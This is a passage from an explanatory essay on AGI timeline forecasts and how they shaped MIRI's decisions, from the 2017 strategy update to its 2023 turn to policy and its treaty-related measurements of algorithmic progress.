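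Progress in AI builds on earlier progress, so it is not quite like rolling a die. Researchers now expect a much shorter wait for human-level AI than they did in 2016. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, saying people might notice timelines getting shorter without knowing how short they were.

Yudkowsky's riskier claim was that many sceptics would believe AGI was imminent only when an AI seemed clever in conversation, by which time it would already be AGI. ChatGPT seemed clever to many people in 2022, and few of them thought it was AGI. He also expected any general alarm to rest on terrible reasoning, but MIRI reported in its strategy update that in 2023 the public and policymakers were more receptive to arguments about extinction than it had expected, and that their responses were "pretty reasonable". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that put the risk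 of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Worrying about AGI therefore became respectable before AGI arrived. As Yudkowsky had predicted, there was still no agreement on how close AGI was or what to do about it.

Forecasters have taken up his challenge to predict what AI will not do in the next two years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to manage 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. The experts had made a definite forecast this time, but it was probably too low, since more than seven months of the year remained.

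### Forecasts and MIRI's decisions

A few months before the essay, MIRI had changed its plans partly because of a forecast. *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) announced that MIRI's senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely. Its researchers gave a moderately higher probability to AGI before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier, although they still saw a medium to high chance that it would take longer. Their reasons included AlphaGo, the growing funding for AI research and the number of leading laboratories that had made AGI their stated goal.

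MIRI concluded that if AGI came soon, few important new organisations would have time to enter the field, so its relations with existing ones such as OpenAI and DeepMind mattered more. It also concluded that AGI that came soon would be more likely to resemble the machine learning systems of the day, so research on those systems was more likely to be useful. MIRI began to explore new kinds of safety research and kept the results private at least until late 2017, partly to avoid helping others build AGI sooner. That winter MIRI (2017) told donors that it hoped to hire around ten more researchers, and pointed them to the strategy update and the fire-alarm essay for its reasons.

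This is the clearest known case of a forecast affecting a MIRI decision, but the effect was limited. MIRI wrote that it had already been moving in both directions for other reasons and was now doing so "more quickly and confidently". MIRI's staff based the forecast on their own judgement. AI Impacts had surveyed hundreds of researchers the year before, but MIRI did not mention the results among its reasons. MIRI knew of the project's work, since its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) promoted two AI Impacts posts about machine learning researchers' opinions alongside Yudkowsky's essay.

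In December 2020 Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". This does not mean that the forecast was wrong, because someone who thinks there is little time left may sensibly try research that is likely to fail. AGI before 2035 also looks more plausible now than it did then.

Few forecasts of AGI have been graded, but MIRI had more success grading forecasts of its own research progress. Soares predicted how much progress it would make each year in five areas of research, on a scale from 1 to 5, and MIRI later graded the results itself. For 2015 and 2016, five of his ten predictions were exactly right. The largest error was in research on how an AI can trust more capable successors, where he predicted a 1 for 2016 and MIRI gave itself a 4.

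When MIRI turned to policy in 2023, timelines were again only part of the reason. It had already expected AGI fairly soon before ChatGPT appeared. The biggest change was that it lost hope in technical solutions and gained some in public opinion. Most of its researchers answered a poll that autumn, and their median estimate was 9 years until AGI, using a definition from Metaculus. The mean was 14.6 years because one person answered 52. A median of 9 years makes slow research less attractive, but MIRI did not say that a longer estimate would have changed its choice. More recently, MIRI has written that the alignment problem is not on course to be solved before the leading companies succeed in building superintelligence. The case for its present strategy depends more on that forecast of which will come first than on any particular date.

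The new strategy also gave MIRI a practical use for measurements. MIRI wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, or at least build the legal and technical means to do so. By 2026 its *Team* page listed at least three technical governance researchers, and Aaron Scher, who was on this team, had published his estimate of algorithmic progress in December 2025. Suppose, for example, that a treaty bans training runs above a certain size, and that a dangerous model currently needs ten times as much computation as the limit. If better algorithms reduce the computation needed threefold each year, the limit works for about two years. If they reduce it 20-fold, as Scher thought most likely for developers who are catching up, it works for about nine months. Negotiators would have to know which figure is closer to the truth before deciding how low to set the limit and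 how often to revise it.

MIRI has also used AI Impacts' survey to persuade the public. In November 2026 Scher said on TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the survey showed the median researcher sees about a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". He did not mention when respondents expected human-level AI. He also overstated the result, because the survey's question was not only about extinction.
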